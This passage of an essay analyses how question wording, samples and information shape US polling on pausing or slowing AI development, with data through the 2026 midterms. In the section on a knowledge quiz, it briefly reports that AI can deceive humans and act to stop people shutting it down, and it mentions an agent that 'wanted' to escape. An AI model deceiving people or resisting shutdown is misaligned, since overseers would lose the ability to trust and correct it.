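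At least one way of asking produces a different answer, which is to ask people about their own lives. When YouGov asked in late May how AI would affect them personally, people were almost evenly split, with 37% expecting a positive effect and 35% a negative one. YouGov (2026) notes that on many subjects Americans tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about other people's. Supporters of the benefits argument can take some encouragement from the fact that over a third of the public expects to gain something from AI, but these people may have future models in mind as well as the ones they already use.

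The CBS result does not show that respondents reject a pause. Some may have taken "stop" to mean stopping permanently or switching off products that people rely on, and a pause need not involve either. Some of those who wanted to slow AI down might see a year's pause as a good way to do it, while others might have had only more careful testing in mind. Slowing down is also the middle option between stopping and carrying on, and people who haven't thought much about a subject often choose the middle option.

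The word "slow" also doesn't specify how long the delay would be. It could describe Anthropic's six-week delay, the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, or a slowdown lasting decades, and a politician could truthfully claim public support for any of them. The CBS result is good evidence that Americans don't want AI development to end, but it doesn't show how much delay they would accept.

### How a question can produce a majority

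In the best-known poll on a pause, conducted in 2023 shortly after the open letter, YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development. The question was more specific than one about pace because it included both an action and a length of time. However, YouGov told respondents that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter in favour of the pause and didn't mention that anyone opposed it, so people who had never considered the subject heard only about experts who supported a pause.

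Verasight's question nine months later was more balanced. It included a reason to speed AI up (better lives and richer economies) and a reason to slow it down (safety), and 47% preferred slowing down. That was 22 points lower than support for a pause, which seems odd because a slowdown is a milder measure.

Wording probably explains much of the gap. YouGov's respondents heard only the case for caution. Verasight's respondents could also choose a neutral position, and 29% did. Among those who took a side, 66% wanted to slow down, so the neutral option alone may have made a large difference. The polls also differed in who took part and when, among other things, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each change in wording contributed. But it seems safe to conclude that the 69% would have been lower if YouGov had also presented the other side.

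Verasight also recorded how strongly people felt. Only 24% of respondents fully favoured a slowdown, about half of everyone who favoured one, and 10% fully favoured speeding up. Many of the rest could presumably change their minds if they heard a good argument or saw what a slowdown involved.

Pollsters can also mention a downside of slowing AI, as in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), which reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. None of the pace questions in the table mentions a downside, and YouGov didn't ask its respondents in 2023 to consider what a six-month pause might delay.

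Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, especially if it sounds reasonable and they have no strong opinion. In late May YouGov showed respondents five statements adapted from remarks by Pope Leo XIV and by leaders and critics of the AI industry, without naming the speakers. Majorities agreed with four of the five. 65% agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up new ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine, and 54% agreed with Altman that it will change jobs much as earlier tools did and let people achieve more.

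In the same poll, 41% expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative, and 17% expected them to be mostly or entirely positive. A person can hold these views together, but a reader who saw only the agreement figures would think Americans were far keener on AI than they are. Asking people whether they support or oppose a pause can exaggerate support in the same way. Asking them to choose between two opposing statements, as Verasight did, reduces the problem.

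Poll sponsors can hire competent pollsters and still get a favourable result by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates AI regulation, and the Future of Life Institute published its own survey in 2025 while campaigning against superintelligence. AI companies run surveys as well. AIPI's June poll also covered 1,007 likely voters rather than all adults, so even an identical question might have produced a different result from AP-NORC's.

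AP-NORC and YouGov recruit people differently. NORC selects its panel by probability sampling, inviting people at random, and interviews some members by telephone. YouGov pays online volunteers, then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. It weighted an earlier AI survey of 2,500 adults, conducted in March, by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote (CBS News, 2026). Weighting can't correct for every difference, and people who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. But 65% in the second YouGov poll and 64% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast, so the type of panel doesn't seem to matter much for that question.

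### Concern about human survival

Two polls from September suggest that the fear of AI threatening human survival, once held mainly by specialists, is now common among Americans. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could pose such a threat. In the other, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

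Far fewer people think disaster is certain. One of YouGov's five statements came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI: "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die." Only 22% agreed, 50% disagreed and 28% were not sure. This is consistent with the 73% figure, because a person can worry about something that probably won't happen. People who reject Yudkowsky's view may still support a pause, since the argument for one doesn't require disaster to be likely.

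Since 2023, YouGov has asked adults how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of humanity. That year, 18% were very concerned and 28% were somewhat concerned. Critics said the framing and the online sample might have influenced the results. YouGov made several changes, asked again and got almost identical results, which is a good reason to trust this finding more than the one about the six-month pause.

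YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the later figures, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned. Unless moderates are much more worried than both, the national figure must be well below Quinnipiac's 73%. "A threat to human survival" is somewhat milder than "the end of humanity", which may explain part of the difference. Concern has still grown since 2023 on YouGov's measure, but almost entirely among liberals.

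Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the September poll that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. A scaling pause would only partly address that worry. It would delay criminals' access to more powerful tools, but they would still have the existing ones, which are already good at finding security flaws.

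### Party and age

Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the gap between them may be growing. In early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said so, according to YouGov (2026). At the end of the month the figures were 71% and 66%. In AP-NORC's September poll they were 76% and 54%, a 22-point gap. The trend is uncertain because AP-NORC used different wording and a different panel. But a growing gap would fit YouGov's finding about liberals and its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans described the risks of AI as very serious.

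President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, under a Republican president, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence had hardly changed. People may partly be judging the government in charge of AI policy, in which case views on a slowdown could change again after an election.

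The parties are closer on regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party prioritize human control, workers and innovation. A slowdown presented as a safety rule might attract more Republicans than one presented as a way to hold back the industry. Only 31% approve of Trump's handling of AI, but few trust the Democrats more on the issue either. On AI, 23% trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

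Differences by age are further evidence that opinions about the pace of AI don't measure how people feel about AI in general. YouGov found in early May that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. But young adults are in some ways more hostile to AI. In the same poll, 60% of them were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 believed that AI does more harm than good.

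### Outside the United States

All the polls above are American, and a pause only in the United States would leave other countries free to continue. Polls elsewhere more often measure general attitudes to AI than support for slowing it down. Ipsos, which surveys many countries, has generally found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

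Surveys of general attitudes toward AI can't show whether a slowdown would be popular in Europe and unpopular in Asia. People who are excited about AI products may still think existing models are good enough for now, and nervous people may prefer strict rules to a delay.

British opinion is the easiest to compare with American opinion. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of British and American research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that people in both countries may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's effects. It also warns against applying its findings elsewhere. Comparable figures on slowing AI, with exact question wording and full results, are hard to find for Britain and the European Union, and harder still for China. The lack of Chinese figures matters most, because Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would get ahead. Without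 them, neither he nor his critics can say with much confidence whether the Chinese public would want its government to keep racing.

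## Whether knowing what AI can do now raises support for a pause

Most poll respondents have never seen what the best AI models can do. Supporters of the benefits argument can therefore claim that polls understate how many people would accept a pause, because anyone who knew how useful existing models are would be more willing to wait for the next ones. A poll that asks people only once can't confirm that this knowledge would cause them to be more willing.

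### Three beliefs that the same facts can change

Learning about existing AI can change people's beliefs about how useful existing models are, how much more the next ones would add, and how dangerous the next ones would be. The last two beliefs correspond to the two sides of the break-even condition, since larger gains from the next models are a reason not to pause and greater danger is a reason to do so. The usefulness of existing models favours a pause only if they can already deliver what people hoped to get from future ones.

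A single fact can change all three beliefs. People who learn that Microsoft's AI system diagnosed simulated cases much better than generalist doctors may decide that existing AI is good enough for now. But they may also notice how fast AI has improved and expect the next system to be even better. An agent that can work alone for hours is useful to both programmers and hackers.

Two imaginary people, Nadia and Tom, watch the same half-hour presentation about the medical results, the programming agents and the break-in at Hugging Face. Nadia runs a school office and has been waiting for AI that can handle timetables and letters. She learns that it already exists. Tom, whose daughter has an incurable muscle disease, had thought of AI as a way to write emails. He now hopes the next model will help find a treatment. The break-in worries them both. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are invented.

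| | Good that a one-year pause would delay | Harm that it would prevent | Supports the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia before | 40 | 30 | No |
| Nadia after | 25 | 45 | Yes |
| Tom before | 30 | 35 | Yes |
| Tom after | 60 | 45 | No |

A pollster who surveyed only Nadia and Tom would find 50% support before and after the presentation and might conclude that it had no effect, although it changed both their minds. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone whether more people would react like Nadia or like Tom.

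### Whether the public is unaware

The best evidence on what people already know comes from two surveys that Anthropic ran in August 2026. Morning Consult, a polling company, questioned 10,980 US adults online between 11 and 23 August, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff between 9 and 12 August. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes the method. Respondents saw eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when they expected AI to be technically able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies chose to use it.

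Staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed much more about the future. 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Sacher and colleagues report that over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

This weakens the claim that people would support a pause if they understood existing AI. If most of them already roughly know what it can do, explaining it will change opinion little. A campaign could change opinion far more by persuading people that AI will improve as fast as Anthropic's staff expect, but that would make the next models seem both more valuable and more dangerous. It would probably also increase fears about jobs. In both surveys, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher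 unemployment, and the link was about equally strong among staff and the public.

But the agreement about the present may be weaker than it looks. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out, which removes many of the people who know least. If 12% to 21% answered "don't know" to the question about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who expected one would be 31% to 34% of everyone asked. Morning Consult also recruited from people who had signed up for online surveys, so it missed adults who don't use the internet.

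People can also know what AI can do without having benefited much from it. Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as other workers who use AI to report very large time savings. When Anthropic put each person's answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied annual growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. According to Park, beliefs about time savings contributed more to that gap than anything else. A campaign might therefore achieve more by showing people how to use AI in their own work than by listing what AI has achieved.

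The public seems to underestimate AI in some fields. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still rate AI below people on every task that Gallup and Bentley University asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including medical advice. That rating is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's results on diagnosis, although diagnosing a simulated patient is only part of giving medical advice.

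Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what AI can do might not make them want it. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults are uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as are comfortable. People who insist on a human check can still benefit from existing AI, but better test scores may not impress them much.

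### People who know more about AI

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey tested what people knew instead of relying on how much they thought they knew. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on 2,000 US adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents judged whether AI could already do various things, and the pollster scored their answers out of 16. High scorers got at least 12 right and low scorers at most 7.

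The survey then described two kinds of future AI. Expert-level AI would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks and work on its own, while superhuman AI would far exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Opinion | High scorers (24% of the sample) | Moderate scorers (61%) | Low scorers (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop expert-level AI, or only once it is confirmed to be controllable and safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
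| Develop expert-level AI through normal business or as fast as possible | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |

People who scored high on knowledge of AI were keener on its medical benefits and also more worried about extinction. On balance they were more cautious, which seems to support the idea that knowledge makes people favour a pause.

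But the test partly measured how dangerous people already thought AI was. Respondents gained points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to stop people shutting it down. Fewer than half got the deception question right, and even fewer got the shutdown question right. If two people know equally much about AI's uses, the one who follows news about its dangers would therefore score higher, and would also be more likely to want strict conditions on developing it. High scorers were also older than average and more likely to have been to college, so their caution may have little to do with what they know about AI.

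The answers about a pause itself are also less favourable than the table suggests. Just under two-thirds of all respondents supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Of the approaches offered, it ranked second among low scorers and among people who had never used AI. It wasn't in the top three for high scorers, whose top choice was regulation like that for medicines. Most high scorers could still have supported a pause, since the ranking shows only that other approaches had more support.

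Low scorers' answers are hard to interpret. A pause was one of their favourite policies, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. Some may have agreed with whatever the pollster suggested. For six of the seven listed benefits, low scorers were less likely than high scorers to see a good reason to develop expert-level AI. They were also less likely to see each of the risks as a good reason not to. People who were unsure or not paying much attention might answer this way, so part of the gap between high and low scorers may come from how carefully they took the survey.

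People who consider themselves knowledgeable give different answers from those who do well on a test. Among respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily AI users and 52% of those who worked in AI. Some of them presumably like the technology because they are good at using it or earn a living from it.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked people how much they knew about AI. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 50% were very concerned about AI and 12% were very excited. Of those who said they knew hardly anything, 31% were very concerned and 3% were very excited. Only about 200 people said they knew a great deal, but the difference in concern is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. People who feel well informed seem more likely to be very concerned and more likely to be very excited, as one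 would expect if the same facts make AI look both more useful and more dangerous.

An information campaign would also need a messenger whom people trust. Bryson Gillette found that one in five adults trust nobody for guidance on AI safety. That share rises to 35% among those who have never used AI, who may therefore be the hardest to convince even though they have the most to learn.

### More use and worse attitudes

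Americans used AI more in March 2026 than in April 2025 but liked it less, according to Quinnipiac University (2026), which compares answers to questions it asked in both months.

| Share of US adults | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Had used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI | 47% | 45% |
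| Expected more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expected more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| Expected fewer job opportunities | 56% | 70% |

These figures don't fit well with the idea that people turn against AI once they try it. The share who had never used AI fell by six points, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by ten points for education and eleven for daily life. Even if every new user had come to expect more harm than good, attitudes must also have worsened among existing users or people who had still never tried AI. Many more people used AI for research, but no more of them felt that they knew much about it.

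Part of the change came from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion about AI in education fell from 15% to 9%. Among those who had an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 63% to 70%, which is smaller than the overall change but still substantial. The pollsters also read out a different list of AI activities in 2026, which may have reminded some people that they had used AI.

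In Gallup's figures, which cover a longer period, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Fewer people also rate AI below humans at driving, financial advice and medical advice than did in 2023. If greater awareness of AI's abilities reliably made people either friendlier or more hostile to it, attitudes would probably not have improved for two years and then worsened.

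Views of AI worsened most among young adults. Among those aged 18 to 29, 27% thought in 2024 that AI did more harm than good, and 47% thought so in 2026. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year. Generation Z also claims to know more about AI than older generations do, and 81% of its members told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities. But people starting their careers have reason to worry about jobs however much they know about AI. Generation Z was no more worried than older generations when Quinnipiac asked about concern over AI in general.

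Regular users of AI are much more positive about it than other people, the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people hostile to it. In an earlier YouGov poll, 56% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 17% a negative one, compared with 19% and 50% of everyone else. YouGov (2026) likewise found in March 2026 that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected its effects to be mostly or entirely negative.

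That gap doesn't prove that using AI makes people like it, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that the share of US adults who had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. If starting to use AI weekly made people as positive as YouGov's existing weekly users, the share of the public expecting a positive effect should have risen by about five points (13% of adults × a gap of 37 points). On Quinnipiac's question about daily life, optimism fell four points over much of that period. The two polls asked different things, but they give no sign that wider use is making the public more positive about AI.

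Many other things happened between these surveys. Teachers had to deal with AI-written homework, companies blamed AI for job cuts, and the government's approach to AI became a political issue. Some people started using AI only because an employer required it, and may have resented it from the start. Each survey also used a different sample, so the results can't show whether the people who started using AI were the ones who changed their minds. A survey that followed the same people could show that, but something else might still have caused both their AI use and their change of opinion.

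Daily users can also have mixed feelings. Rainie and Anderson report that most users were generally positive about their own experience, yet 51% felt that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers. These findings are weak evidence of what users think about training larger models.

### What happened after one public talk

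A before-and-after survey of the same people comes closer to showing cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes one at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, followed by audience questions.

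About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers to the subject changed the most:

| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
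|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

An hour of argument evidently raised some people's estimates of the danger, although 61% of the audience didn't change theirs. Larger effects on newcomers would help a public campaign, since most of the public are newcomers, but this audience was not representative of the public. Its median estimate before the talk was already in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% when AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023.

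The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have given a higher number the second time because they felt it was expected, though the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Everyone answered the second survey at the event, so the results can't show whether the change lasted.

A larger problem for the benefits argument is that the talk was about future superintelligence and the surveys were about risk. The surveys had no questions about whether existing models were useful, how much people would lose by waiting, or whether they supported a pause. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% of the audience agreed before Soares spoke. The study therefore gives some evidence that argument can make AI seem more dangerous, but it can't show whether a demonstration of existing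 AI would make people more willing to wait.

### Polling around the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in might have served as a natural experiment, in which an outside event, rather than a researcher, suddenly gives many people new information. That would require pollsters to have asked the same question in the same way shortly before and after OpenAI disclosed the break-in in late July.

Most of the repeated questions weren't asked both before and after the disclosure. Quinnipiac's comparison ended in March. Anthropic had Morning Consult repeat its August survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, but both rounds came after the disclosure. Between the rounds, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, more than chance alone would normally produce in samples of that size. The growth rate implied by the median person's answers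 hardly changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%. Expectations of what AI will be able to do can evidently change within weeks, but the survey didn't ask about a pause.

Comparing the May and September polls on the pace of AI doesn't solve the problem, because different pollsters ran them with different questions and panels. YouGov reported in September that concerns about AI were "rising quickly", which is consistent with the summer's news having an effect but doesn't show that the break-in in particular caused the rise.

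Later polls may help a little. Yam and colleagues surveyed people for Pew between 22 and 28 June, about a month before the disclosure, so repeating their questions would allow a fairly close comparison of views on AI in healthcare. Anthropic plans to repeat its Public Record survey, which questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. The sample is large enough to detect small changes, but many other events will have affected people's answers in the intervening year.

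Even perfectly timed polls would leave some doubt about what caused any change in opinion, because the employees' letter appeared within days of the disclosure and more warnings from the industry followed. A poll already under way when the news broke would be the cleanest test, because researchers could compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. It would still mainly show how opinion changes when AI seems more dangerous, since people who heard about the break-in didn't necessarily learn anything about how useful existing models are.

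### An experiment that would settle it

None of these surveys included an information experiment, in which a random subset of respondents learns what existing AI can do before all respondents answer a question about a pause. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and could separate the three beliefs.

Researchers could prepare three short presentations. One would let people try a current model on a task from their own life, one would describe what the next models might plausibly add, and one would explain the dangers, including the break-in. For each presentation separately, researchers would randomly assign each person to see either it or an unrelated video of the same length. This creates eight groups, from people who see none to people who see all three.

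Everyone would then say whether they support a one-year halt to training more capable models. The question would have to explain that existing tools would stay available and that the halt might delay some medical or scientific advances. Respondents would also rate the usefulness of existing models, the likely gains from the next ones, and the danger. Those ratings would show whether people were responding like Nadia or like Tom.

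The presentations also need careful wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views on issues such as humans losing control of it. If it does, saying that an agent "wanted" to escape might frighten people more than a plain account of the same event.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in support, researchers need about 1,600 people who saw a presentation and 1,600 who didn't. Because the three presentations are assigned independently, researchers can test all three on the same 3,200 people. Finding out whether one presentation changes the effect of another by five points would take about four times as many people, or 12,800. That is only slightly larger than the survey Morning Consult ran for Anthropic in August.

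If trying a current model raised support for a pause, that would be direct evidence for the benefits argument's claim about the public. If it lowered support, and people's ratings showed they now expected more from the next models, advertising the benefits of existing AI would be a poor way to campaign for a pause. The average could also hide opposite effects in different groups, so researchers should decide in advance which groups to compare, such as people with a serious illness in the family and people who fear for their jobs.

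The researchers should ask everyone again about six weeks later, because an effect that faded by then would be of little use to a government that needed public support for a whole year. If a third of the participants dropped out before the second survey, the researchers would need to start with 4,800 to keep 3,200.

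## Whether people would accept a stop in practice

Even if an information campaign led most people to tell pollsters that they supported a pause, they might not accept one in practice. A critic of the benefits argument would say that people ask for caution in polls because answering doesn't require them to give anything up. More than a billion people use AI, many of them depend on it at work, and they want the better versions that companies keep releasing. On this view, a pause would stay popular only until someone fell ill with a disease that a better model might have helped to cure, pension funds lost money, or people in China had better assistants than Americans did. Voters would then turn on the politicians responsible, and the pause would end early, having delayed the benefits without making anyone much safer.

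This objection combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The critic assumes that people value AI too much to go without it, and that missing an improvement would upset them about as much as losing what they have. The critic also assumes that support for caution falls once people have to give something up for it, that few voters care enough about AI to defend a pause, and that restraints on useful technologies tend to weaken over time.

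### Losing a tool and missing a better one

Economists have tested the first claim by offering people money to go without AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused at each amount shows how much users value their access.

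| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum that half of users would accept (median) | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Average sum needed (mean) | $98 | $124.50 |
| Adult users in the United States | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value to users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026. The team's first estimate was $97 billion for 2024, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

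The typical user is much less attached to AI than these totals suggest. Half of American users would give it up for a month for roughly the price of a takeaway lunch. The average is much higher, at $124.50, because some people would need hundreds of dollars and 12% refused even $500. Those 12% account for about $60 of the average, although the method counts each of them as wanting only $500. If a government took AI tools away, most of the anger would probably come from a fairly small group of heavy users.

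The answers are hypothetical, since nobody lost access, and people who join online surveys may be unusually fond of digital tools. A month is also short enough that people could put off the work they would have used AI for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people might want more than twelve times the one-month amount to go without AI for a year.

A scaling pause would not take these tools away, which is a bigger problem for the critic. The researchers measured willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give up something they already have. Economists have long found that people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. During a pause, users would keep their current model and miss an improvement they had never tried. To measure that loss, researchers would have to ask what people would pay to get next year's model on time, or what they would want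 in return for using today's model for another year, and the Stanford surveys included neither question.

Changes in the results over time give a rough answer. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the median value per user rose by about $8 a month and the mean by $26.50. If better models caused the whole increase, $8 is about what a typical user would have lost each month by staying with the models of July 2025. The true figure could be lower, because people also found more uses for AI in those eight months. Between March and July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, even though companies kept releasing better models. New users may have cared less about AI than earlier ones. Still, the typical user doesn't seem to place a high value on each new generation of models.

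When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in August 2025, so many customers complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. In the spring of 2023, a dispute with Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks, and Italian demand jumped for VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Both cases suggest that people resist losing AI tools, but neither shows that they would resist a delay in getting new ones.

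Some people would still feel a delay as a loss. Tom, the imaginary father in the earlier example, hopes the next model will help find a treatment for his daughter, and keeping his chatbot would be little comfort to him. Users may also have come to expect regular upgrades, as they do with phones. Part of the benefit of a better model is an advantage over colleagues or competitors who don't have it. A pause that applied to everyone wouldn't take away that advantage, but a pause in one country could leave its firms behind foreign rivals.

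### Questions that put a price on caution

A few pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution about AI and something they might have to give up for it. The best-known questions come from the 2025 Axios Harris poll and two Fox News polls of about 1,000 registered voters each (Balara, 2025, 2026, *Fox News Poll*).

| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies should take their time and get AI right at the first attempt, even if breakthroughs come later: 77% | Companies should develop AI quickly to speed breakthroughs, even if they make mistakes: 23% |
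| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US: 8 in 10 | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: 2 in 10 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation should put protecting the public first: 80% | Regulation should put promoting innovation first: 19% |

Voters preferred caution by about the same margin whether the alternative was faster breakthroughs, a lead over China or more innovation. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that support collapses once people hear what they would give up. Only a fifth of voters chose a lead over China, which is supposed to be the best argument against slowing down.

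The December poll also shows that many people who use AI want caution. 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, and about 20% preferred speed. Even if everyone who preferred speed was a monthly user, another 28% of voters used AI monthly and wanted care, which is at least 58% of monthly users. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, and also more likely to want a careful approach.

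However, the age pattern reversed in May. Only 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. The oldest group was also the most cautious in the Axios poll, where 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. Older people may be more willing to give up new products than to let China get ahead, while younger people may be more willing to let China get ahead than to give up new products. If so, which age group turned against a pause would depend on which of these losses it caused.

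The wording of all three questions favors the cautious answer. Hardly anyone objects to getting things right the first time, and "careful" has positive connotations. The Axios Harris question also linked the faster option to mistakes. None of the cautious answers describes a pause, and someone who wants companies to be careful may only want them to test their products properly. Verasight's question was more balanced and included a neutral option, and 47% favored slowing down.

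The drawbacks described in the questions are also vague and fall on other people. A respondent can accept delayed "breakthroughs" without thinking of a particular illness, and can treat a lead over China as the government's concern. Respondents didn't have to imagine their own savings shrinking because AI companies' shares fell, a child's treatment coming two years late, or losing a job building data centres. The questions also don't specify how long the delay would last.

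The same questions leave out the personal costs of going fast. Someone who expects a better model to replace them at work would gain from a pause, at least for a while, and about eight in ten Americans want the government to protect workers from AI. Adding realistic personal costs of both pausing and going fast might therefore raise or lower support for a pause. A pollster could test how much people would accept by telling each group of respondents that a pause would have a different cost, such as a 2%, 5% or 10% fall in their retirement savings, and seeing at what point a majority no longer supports it.

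One poll question comes closer to a real policy choice. In a CNBC poll from October, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. MAGA supporters are probably among the voters least sympathetic to a pause, since Trump opposes slowing down. But the result suggests that many people who would otherwise choose a pause could choose regulation without a halt if it were offered. CBS's finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it is consistent with this.

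Voters are less united about working with other governments, which most serious proposals for a pause require. In the May Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

### How AI ranked in the 2026 midterms

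Even people who would give something up for a pause may not care enough to insist on it when a government is tempted to drop it. Political scientists call the weight that voters give an issue its salience. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of AI's salience since the industry's warnings that summer. Most of the questions were about data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run models.

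*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects most of the surveys. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) is the source for the October NBC poll.

| Survey | Question | Result for AI or data centres | Results for other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor in vote for Congress | 56% (23% crucial, 33% major) | Corruption 90%, cost of living 89%, war in Iran 74%, immigration enforcement 73% |
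| AP Voter Poll | "Crucial" to vote | About 25% | Corruption and cost of living well ahead |
| NBC poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% | Cost of living came first |
| TrueDot, 29 October, paid for by OpenAI | Most important issue in vote | 3%, 14th out of 15 | |

These figures are consistent, because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call several issues major factors. Prices mattered far more to most people than AI did. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). A month earlier, 84% of registered voters had told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

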